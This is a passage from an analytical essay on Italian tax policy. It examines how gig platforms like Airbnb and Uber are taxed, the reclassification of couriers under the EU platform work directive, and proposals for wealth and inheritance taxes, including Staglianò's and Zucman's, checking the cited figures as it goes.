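The driver still owes tax and contributions. Amaddeo and Giorgi (2026) point out in *Alcune riflessioni sul trattamento fiscale dei gig-worker* that a self-employed person is responsible for paying both. They think the Italian tax authorities have little to gain from proving that a courier is really an employee, because the extra tax would be modest or even zero. Treating couriers as self-employed is more likely to reduce contributions and pensions than income tax.

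Platform work is also still uncommon in Italy. *Lavoro virtuale nel mondo reale* (Bergamante, Della Ratta and colleagues, 2022) reports 570,521 platform workers, or 1.3% of people aged 18 to 74, based on a 2021 survey by INAPP, Italy's public institute for policy analysis. That is too few to bring down a welfare state. Staglianò accepts that the numbers are small, but he thinks doctors, engineers and lawyers could end up working this way too. The warning about the welfare state depends on that happening.

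### The 69,168 euros

A slide in Staglianò's talk on automation, *Al tuo posto*, shows a tax payment of 69,168 euros in France in 2015 next to the figure of 481 million euros. The slide doesn't name the company, which is Airbnb. The Irish Times' *Airbnb paid just €70,000 in tax in France in 2015 claims paper* gives exactly the same sum, and The Local adds that it was corporation tax and that France was Airbnb's second-largest market.

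The slide also has "12% = 65m€", apparently Airbnb's commission. The 12% is probably a share of what guests paid in total, since 12% of 481 million euros is only about 58 million. According to Le Figaro's *Airbnb has paid less than 70,000 euros in taxes in France* (2016), Airbnb had said that it paid out 481 million. If hosts received that amount after Airbnb took its 12%, guests paid about 547 million, and 12% of that is just over 65 million.

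The tax was then about 0.1% of the commission. The bill was low because Airbnb's French company declared a profit of only 166,373 euros before tax. It paid about 42% of that, more than the standard French rate of a third. The company had revenue of only about 5 million euros because officially it just provided marketing services, while the commissions went to Ireland.

Nobody outside Airbnb knows how much profit it made on French bookings, and a young company that is spending heavily may not make much. If it had made a 10% profit on the 65 million and declared it in France, the tax would have been about 2.2 million euros, roughly thirty times what it paid. Staglianò's example still holds, but the comparison with 481 million is unfair because most of that money belonged to the hosts and was taxable as their income.

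In written questions to the French government, the deputies Prud'homme (*Incitation à la fraude fiscale d'une plateforme de location de logements*) and Chenu (*Le montant dérisoire de l'imposition de la plateforme de location Airbnb*) put Airbnb's tax at 92,944 euros for 2016 and 148,138 euros for 2018. In his 2020 book on the company, Staglianò again complained about how little tax it paid, according to Citywire (2020).

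### Taxing the platforms

Governments have tried to get round the problem by taxing revenue instead of profit. France introduced a 3% tax on the digital revenue of large companies in 2019, and Italy did the same in 2020. On a commission of 65 million euros, the tax is 1.95 million, wherever the company books its profits. But a platform that makes a loss owes as much as a highly profitable one with the same revenue, and either can try to pass the cost on to its users.

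An international agreement would be better, but Amaddeo and Giorgi report that OECD talks on where digital companies should pay tax were still far from a shared solution in July 2026. Countries have therefore gone ahead with their own taxes.

Italy has had more success taxing the rent that hosts earn through Airbnb. It requires platforms to withhold tax from short-term rents and to report what hosts earn. Airbnb challenged these rules. Marinello (2023) explains in *Le piattaforme digitali della sharing economy e il regime fiscale italiano* that the EU's Court of Justice allowed both obligations in December 2022 but struck down a requirement to appoint a tax representative in Italy. A year after the ruling, Milan prosecutors had a large sum seized from the company over unpaid tax on rents, and Airbnb settled with the tax authorities for 576 million euros. The Irish Times' *Pretax profits more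 than double at Airbnb’s Irish unit* (2025) reports another settlement, of 179 million, in January 2025.

Repetti (2023), in *Airbnb e le tasse*, a paper for the free-market Istituto Bruno Leoni, sees the seizure as an attempt to use laws and courts to stop time and new forms of business. Still, Airbnb kept operating in Italy. The Italian sums are thousands of times larger than the French tax bill, mostly because Italy pursued tax on the rents, which are much larger than Airbnb's commission.

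### Making gig workers employees

The other way to make platforms pay is to reclassify gig workers as employees. The platform would then have to withhold their income tax, pay contributions and give them rights such as paid holidays.

Staglianò welcomes several steps in this direction. In 2016 a London employment tribunal ruled that two Uber drivers were not self-employed, and the UK Supreme Court agreed five years later. The drivers were placed in a British category between self-employment and full employment, which carries the minimum wage and holiday pay. In Milan, a court put Uber's Italian branch under outside supervision over the exploitation of couriers, some of whom earned 3 euros a delivery and had their tips withheld. A conviction in October 2021 brought 44 of the couriers 10,000 euros each.

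Italy's 2019 law on couriers disappointed Staglianò. It gave unions and employers until November 2020 to agree their own terms, and he says couriers would otherwise have counted as employees. The law was narrower than that. Without an agreement, platforms had to guarantee a minimum hourly rate and could no longer pay purely by the delivery. A month before the deadline, the right-wing union UGL signed a deal with the delivery companies that kept couriers self-employed. Staglianò calls UGL a classic "yellow union", one that serves the employer.

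For him, the most important change came in December 2021, when the European Commission proposed treating platform workers as employees in most cases. The EU adopted a directive in October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive requires courts to look at how people actually work, whatever their contract says. It also creates a presumption of employment, which makes it easier for workers to win a dispute over their status. Amaddeo and Giorgi note that the presumption doesn't apply in tax cases unless a country decides otherwise, so it helps workers more than tax authorities.

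According to Amaddeo and Giorgi, Italian judges now tend to see couriers either as employees or as self-employed people whose work someone else organises, and most judges give the second group nearly all the protections of the first.

### Is a platform an employer?

Del Prato and Stagnaro (2018), in *Take it easy, rider!*, also for the Istituto Bruno Leoni, think reclassification rests on a misunderstanding of what platforms are. They start from economist Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that companies exist because finding and bargaining with a new supplier for every task is expensive, so it is often cheaper to hire somebody and give orders. Apps reduce that expense. On this view, a platform is a two-sided market that brings customers and couriers together and sells the introduction, much as a switchboard does for taxis. A courier can decide when to work and turn down a job, which an employee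 can't.

This describes Airbnb fairly well, since hosts set their own prices. It describes Uber much less well, because Uber runs a market but also directs its drivers. It sets the fare and the route and, according to Staglianò, drops drivers whose average rating falls below 4.7 out of 5.

Workers are also less free to refuse jobs than they seem. Bergamante and colleagues found that workers who got bad ratings or weren't available tended to get worse hours or lose the best-paid jobs. About 59% of workers said the platform judged them by how many jobs they completed.

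Del Prato and Stagnaro had better evidence for their claim that gig work is mostly a sideline. They cite a survey that found about 700,000 gig workers in Italy, of whom just over 20% had it as their main job and 150,000 lived on it alone. In INAPP's 2021 survey, however, 48% of platform workers were employed people who called it their main activity. The share who described the income as essential or important had risen from 49% in 2018 to 80%, and about half said they had taken the work because they had no alternative. The 20% and 48% figures are hard to compare because the two surveys defined gig work differently. The rise from 49% to 80% comes from INAPP's own figures, but the pandemic had closed many other jobs, so some of it may have been temporary.

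Only 11% of the workers in the INAPP survey had an employee's contract, and 31% had no written contract. Reclassification could therefore change a lot, and the cost doesn't look ruinous. Bergamante and colleagues give an estimate of up to 4.5 billion euros a year for platforms across the EU. That is about 1,100 euros a year for each of the roughly four million workers Staglianò expected the rules to cover.

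Even so, Staglianò doesn't think employee status is the only answer. Some couriers he knows have mixed feelings about it because they like deciding when to open and close the app. He suspects there are other ways to protect their rights, but doesn't say what they are. Del Prato and Stagnaro would accept making platforms check that workers have proper insurance, which would help a courier who gets knocked off a bicycle. But it wouldn't pay for the courier's pension, and Staglianò's original worry about the welfare state was the missing contributions.

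## Taxing large fortunes

A tax on large fortunes avoids the problems of defining a robot and deciding whether a platform courier is an employee. Staglianò argues for it more openly than for any other remedy.

Staglianò came to the subject of taxing large fortunes through wages. In the prologue to *Hanno vinto i ricchi*, he describes touring Italy with a stage show about technology billionaires. One of the last slides was the OECD chart that ranks Italian wages last, and he would ask how this had happened and why the left hadn't printed the chart the size of a mural. Nobody took up the question, so he wrote the book. Its title echoes the investor Warren Buffett's remark that class war exists and the very rich, like him, have won it.

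In "Sempre piú disuguali" ("More and more unequal"), the first chapter of *Tassare i milionari* (Einaudi), Staglianò argues that capital has gained at workers' expense for forty years. Real wages have fallen, yet employees and pensioners still pay for the welfare state. He says multimillionaires treat Italy as a tax haven and contribute little or nothing in tax, even when they die.

### Checking the figures

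Staglianò writes that labour's share of value added (what a company's output is worth beyond the materials and services it buys) fell by 12 points between 2020 and 2023, while the share going to profits rose by 14%. He took both figures from a newspaper article by Riccardo Gallo, of Sapienza University in Rome, based on a report by Gallo and his colleagues, *Dinamica dei redditi, recenti squilibri nell’industria italiana* (Bellomo, Croce and colleagues, 2024). The report gives the same 12-point fall for labour, but the share going to profits rose by 14 percentage points, not 14%. Staglianò also says that managers took the extra share. According to the report, it went to shareholders, who took about 80% of the profits as dividends.

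The bigger problem is that the 12-point fall covers only 1,900 medium and large industrial companies, not the whole economy, and is measured from 2020, when the pandemic had probably pushed profits unusually low. The same report has a broader measure, based on Eurostat data for all industry except construction, in which labour's share in 2022 was 9% below its 2019 level. If labour began with about 60% of value added, that is a fall of five or six points, roughly half of what Staglianò reports. Labour's share also fell in Germany, by 6.8%, but rose slightly in France.

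The long decline was much slower. Staglianò (2023), in *Padroni più ricchi, lavoratori più poveri*, an interview with the Belgian economist Jan Eeckhout, puts labour's share at 65% before Margaret Thatcher and about 58% in 2017, a fall of about seven points in nearly forty years. A drop of 12 points in three years can't simply be a continuation of that decline. Bellomo and colleagues mostly blame inflation, which raised companies' prices while unions were slow to renegotiate pay.

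Staglianò is right that Italian wages have done terribly, but whether they shrank depends on the source and the final year. He notes that the OECD figure briefly turned positive in 2021. Bellomo and colleagues cite INAPP's estimate that real wages rose 1% in thirty years, against 32.5% across the OECD. His claim, credited to Oxfam, that the working class lost about 15% between 2019 and 2023 looks too high. Hourly pay in industry rose 6.6% from 2019 to 2022 while consumer prices rose 10.7%, a real loss of just under 4%, and one more bad year would not bring that close to 15%.

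The figure for billionaires comes from a list by the bank UBS. Staglianò writes that Italy's billionaires "grew" by 10% in a year, twenty times the forecast growth of GDP, but it isn't clear whether he means their number or their wealth. If he means their number, the comparison with GDP means very little, because a small rise in a share price can turn someone with 950 million into a billionaire. The comparison makes more sense if he means their wealth, but a single year is weak evidence of a forty-year trend, since fortunes made of shares can drop by 10% just as quickly.

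The claim that employees and pensioners pay over 80% of taxes has no footnote. It is about right for Irpef, the personal income tax, but Irpef brings in only around two fifths of the state's tax revenue. For the claim to hold for all taxes, employees and pensioners would also have to pay four fifths of everything else, including the tax on company profits, which is very unlikely. The Irpef figure still helps Staglianò's case, because Italy taxes most dividends and capital gains separately, at a flat 26%, so much of rich people's income never enters Irpef.

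### Which taxes he supports

According to the publisher's description of his 2026 book, Staglianò wants a "small" wealth tax, at an unspecified rate, on the richest 0.1% of Italians. The reason given is that the richest 7% pay less tax than an honest member of the middle class. This must mean tax as a share of income, since rich people pay more in euros. Economists in Pisa and Milan have found a similar pattern, with the effective tax rate falling among the top 5% of earners.

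Italy already taxes several kinds of wealth separately. imgpress' *Tassa patrimoniale* (2026) lists a property tax on second homes, a stamp duty of 0.20% on financial products and two taxes on assets held abroad. None of these taxes is based on a person's total wealth, so someone with two small flats can pay a larger share of their wealth in tax than someone who owns a company.

Staglianò also favours taxing inheritances, but again names no rate. He quotes Winston Churchill, who saw inheritance tax as a corrective against "a race of idle rich", and complains that hardly anyone except Bernie Sanders talks like that now. At present a child who inherits 10 million euros from a parent pays nothing on the first million and 4% on the rest, or 360,000 euros. A child who inherits a controlling stake in the family company and keeps control for five years usually pays no tax on it.

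His third complaint, about tax havens, also applies to Italy's regime for rich newcomers. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that 4,500 foreign millionaires have arrived in recent years, attracted by a flat charge of 200,000 euros a year on all their foreign income. The 2026 budget raised the charge to 300,000 euros for new arrivals. Someone with 20 million euros of foreign income who pays the 200,000-euro charge is taxed at 1%. Ending the regime would follow from Staglianò's argument, but his opening chapter doesn't mention it by name or call for its abolition.

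### Zucman's minimum tax

The French economist Gabriel Zucman proposes that anyone with at least 100 million euros pay at least 2% of that wealth in tax each year, according to Prospect's *Gabriel Zucman* (2026). Taxes the person already pays would count towards the 2%.

Someone with a fortune of 500 million euros who pays 1 million a year in tax would owe another 9 million, because the minimum is 2% of the fortune, or 10 million. Someone equally rich who already paid 10 million would owe nothing extra, and neither would anyone with 99 million, however little they paid. If the 500 million earned 5% a year, or 25 million, the 10 million minimum would take 40% of the return and the fortune could still grow.

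A payment of 1 million is 0.2% of the fortune, which is the effective rate that L'Indipendente's *Una patrimoniale europea del 3% sui super ricchi porterebbe 121 miliardi l’anno* (2025) gives for billionaires. Zucman explains in *I miliardari non pagano l’imposta sul reddito* how they keep their tax this low, usually legally. Their dividends go to a holding company that they own, and the income that builds up there isn't taxed. They can use the money to buy other companies, newspapers or property without receiving it as personal income.

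In France the tax would have applied to about 1,800 people. Montefiori (2025) reports in *Tassare i super-ricchi è correggere un'anomalia nel cuore della società* that Joseph Stiglitz defended it before the French parliament, while Bernard Arnault, head of the luxury group LVMH, said Zucman wanted to destroy the liberal economy. The National Assembly rejected the tax that October.

Staglianò and Zucman agree on the principle, but Staglianò's tax, as his publisher describes it, would apply to the richest 0.1% of Italian adults, about 50,000 people and nearly thirty times as many as Zucman would tax in France. Oxfam's Italian branch has put the entry point for this group at about 5.4 million euros. *Patrimoniale Avs, Fratoianni spiega come funzionerà. “Tassa solo oltre i 5 milioni* (Micocci, 2026) reports a similar threshold, 5 million, in the plan of the Greens and Left Alliance, a small left-wing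 party. Because Staglianò's threshold is lower than Zucman's, his tax is harder to present as one only for billionaires.

### Is automation to blame?

In the opening of *Tassare i milionari*, Staglianò blames capital's war on labour and does not mention robots. His closest reference to technology is a remark by the historian Guido Alfani that globalization has multiplied the chances of getting rich, especially in digital business. The remark faintly recalls the discussion of winner-takes-all markets in *Al posto tuo*.

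The interview with Eeckhout connects the two subjects much more directly. When Staglianò asked why money had moved from workers to companies, Eeckhout first named automation, which lets companies produce more with fewer workers, and then globalization. Staglianò pressed him on AI, asking whether the new jobs might be pointless. Eeckhout shared that worry, but his remedies were stronger competition authorities and "much more redistribution". The argument that automation enriches owners and that the state should redistribute the gains is therefore Eeckhout's, although it appeared under Staglianò's byline.

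Staglianò talked about machines taking jobs at the Trento economics festival in June 2016, and returned in May 2026 to present *Tassare i milionari*. The programme entry, Festival dell'Economia's *Tax the millionaires. Take the rich to give to the poor* (2026), lists the event under economic policies and doesn't mention automation.

Leaving robots out may be wise, at least for the recent figures. Bellomo and colleagues found that the companies in their sample employed 4% more people in 2023 than in 2019, and that the average age of their plant and equipment stayed at 19 years. Companies replacing workers with robots would normally have newer machines and fewer employees. The fall in labour's share since 2020 therefore has little to do with automation, though automation may well have contributed to the longer decline.

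Others have made the connection that Staglianò leaves out. The Italian economist Nannicini, drawing on Korinek and Lockwood, shares OpenAI's worry that AI may erode the taxes that pay for welfare. He would first shift taxes from labour to consumption and to the rents and monopolies of the digital economy. Daron Acemoglu, who studied the handloom weavers, was one of seven Nobel-winning economists who backed a 2% minimum tax on the very rich in 2025. Terzogiornale's *Per una patrimoniale globale* (2025) cites Zucman's estimate that such a tax on the world's billionaires would raise 250 billion dollars a year.

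### The Italian dispute

Giorgia Meloni has promised that there will be no wealth tax (*patrimoniale*) while she governs. The economist Granaglia, in *Patrimoniale perché no*, finds strong resistance on the centre-left too, as if saying the word lost votes. She points out that public finance textbooks contain many arguments for such a tax, starting with the constitutional principle that people should contribute according to their means. Staglianò thinks the tax is popular in polls and seems politically dangerous only because politicians have explained it so badly.

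The most common objection is that the rich will leave. The economist Carlo Cottarelli makes it in il Giornale's *Carlo Cottarelli* (2026), and calls the idea of going after large fortunes an obsession. Another economist, Giulio Sapelli, says in *Patrimoniale, Sapelli boccia Bonelli e Fratoianni* (Feleppa, 2026) that a wealth tax is "an absolute stupidity" that frightens capital away. The Democratic Party, the largest on the centre-left, also fears this unless Europe agrees common rules, according to *Patrimoniale, Fratoianni insiste* (Briotti, 2026).

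Zucman replies that if every French billionaire moved to the Cayman Islands, France would lose about 0.03% of its tax revenue, because they pay so little now. This is a good answer to the fear that their departure would leave the state poorer, but it doesn't show that the new tax would raise much, since billionaires who left wouldn't pay that either. The French bill would therefore have kept people liable for five years after they moved away.

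Evidence from Scandinavia suggests that most rich people stay when wealth taxes rise. Katrine Jakobsen, Henrik Kleven and colleagues estimated that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point eventually reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers there by about 2%. But a new 2% tax is a bigger change, and people with 100 million euros can move more easily than those with 5 million. Italy's 4,500 newcomers are evidence that some rich people do move abroad to save tax. France's former prime minister François Bayrou accused Italy of unfair competition. Becchetti and Maslennikov (2025) regard the Italian regime as the opposite of Zucman's proposal, and Italy is badly placed to ask its neighbours for common rules while it keeps that regime.

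A second group of critics doubts that a wealth tax would raise the money expected. Leonardi and Rizzo (2026), in *No alla patrimoniale, meglio l’imposta di successione*, cite a European Commission study of existing wealth taxes, which found modest revenue, weak tax bases and many ways to avoid paying. Zucman answers that older taxes had exemptions for the people who should have paid most. The wealth tax that France abolished in 2018 started at 1.3 million euros but exempted shares in a company that the owner ran, so it fell on well-off families and largely missed billionaires.

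The EU Tax Observatory, which Zucman directs, estimates that a 3% tax on fortunes above 100 million euros would raise 15 billion euros a year in Italy. If these people now pay 0.2%, a 3% minimum adds 2.8 percentage points. Zucman's usual rate of 2% would add 1.8 points and raise about 9.6 billion euros. That is a little more than the reddito di cittadinanza cost in its most expensive year, but only about 7% of what Italy spends on public health care. Unless Staglianò's lower threshold brings in far more, the publisher exaggerates considerably in promising that a small tax would change health, education and "the whole of society".

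Valuation is harder because much Italian wealth is in family companies that aren't listed on a stock exchange, so nobody knows their market price. Reichlin argues that leaving these companies out could make the tax regressive, and that including everything else would push people to hold wealth in forms the tax office can't easily detect. In the 500 million example, if the owner persuaded officials that the fortune was worth only 350 million, the extra tax would fall from 9 million to 6 million.

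Staglianò's favourite example of a billionaire is Giovanni Ferrero, whose family company makes Nutella. He calculates that Ferrero is worth about 700,000 average incomes, more than the Roman magnate Crassus was in his day. Ferrero would be hard to tax because his company is unlisted. *Forbes* also gives his home as Brussels, so an Italian tax on residents might raise nothing from him. Zucman and his colleague Emmanuel Saez have suggested letting owners of private companies pay in shares. An owner who claimed a low value for the company would then have to hand over more of it to settle a given bill. But officials would still need a valuation to work out the bill, and paying in shares wouldn't make a resident of Brussels liable for the Italian tax.

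Several critics would prefer to tax inheritances. Leonardi and Rizzo want to use the money to cut taxes on the middle class. Feltri (2026) reports in *Il coraggio fiscale* that the economist Luigi Zingales has proposed a 15% inheritance tax to reduce the contributions of workers under thirty. With the present allowance, a child who inherits 10 million would pay 1.35 million instead of 360,000. Staglianò wants to tax inheritances as well. But Reichlin warns that inheritance taxes are also easy to avoid and raise very little, even if they can be justified as a way to improve social mobility. A new one would miss most of the largest fortunes unless parliament also ended the exemption for family companies, which would bring back the problem of valuing them. It could also collect nothing for thirty years from a fortune that Zucman would tax every year.

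Liberati and Paradiso (2026), in *Tassare i ricchi*, think the slogan distracts from the deeper failure of the income tax, which would already reach the rich if it worked. Zucman largely agrees. He calls his minimum tax a way to complete the income tax, and bases it on wealth because the income disappears into holding companies. The alternative would be to tax the profits inside a holding company as if the owner had received them. The state would then not have to value the whole fortune every year, but it would still have to work out which profits belong to whom.

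The centre-left parties have not agreed on the tax. The Five Star Movement opposed it in June 2026, and Gianni (2026) was still complaining about the allies' disagreement that December in *L'improrogabile necessità di tassare la ricchezza*. Jacobin Italia's *Tassare i super ricchi è il primo passo* (2026) suggests that the real argument against taxing the rich may be growing distrust of how the state would spend the money. Better valuations and exit rules don't address that distrust. Staglianò's promise of better hospitals and schools is meant to, but it will persuade only people who believe the money would reach those services.
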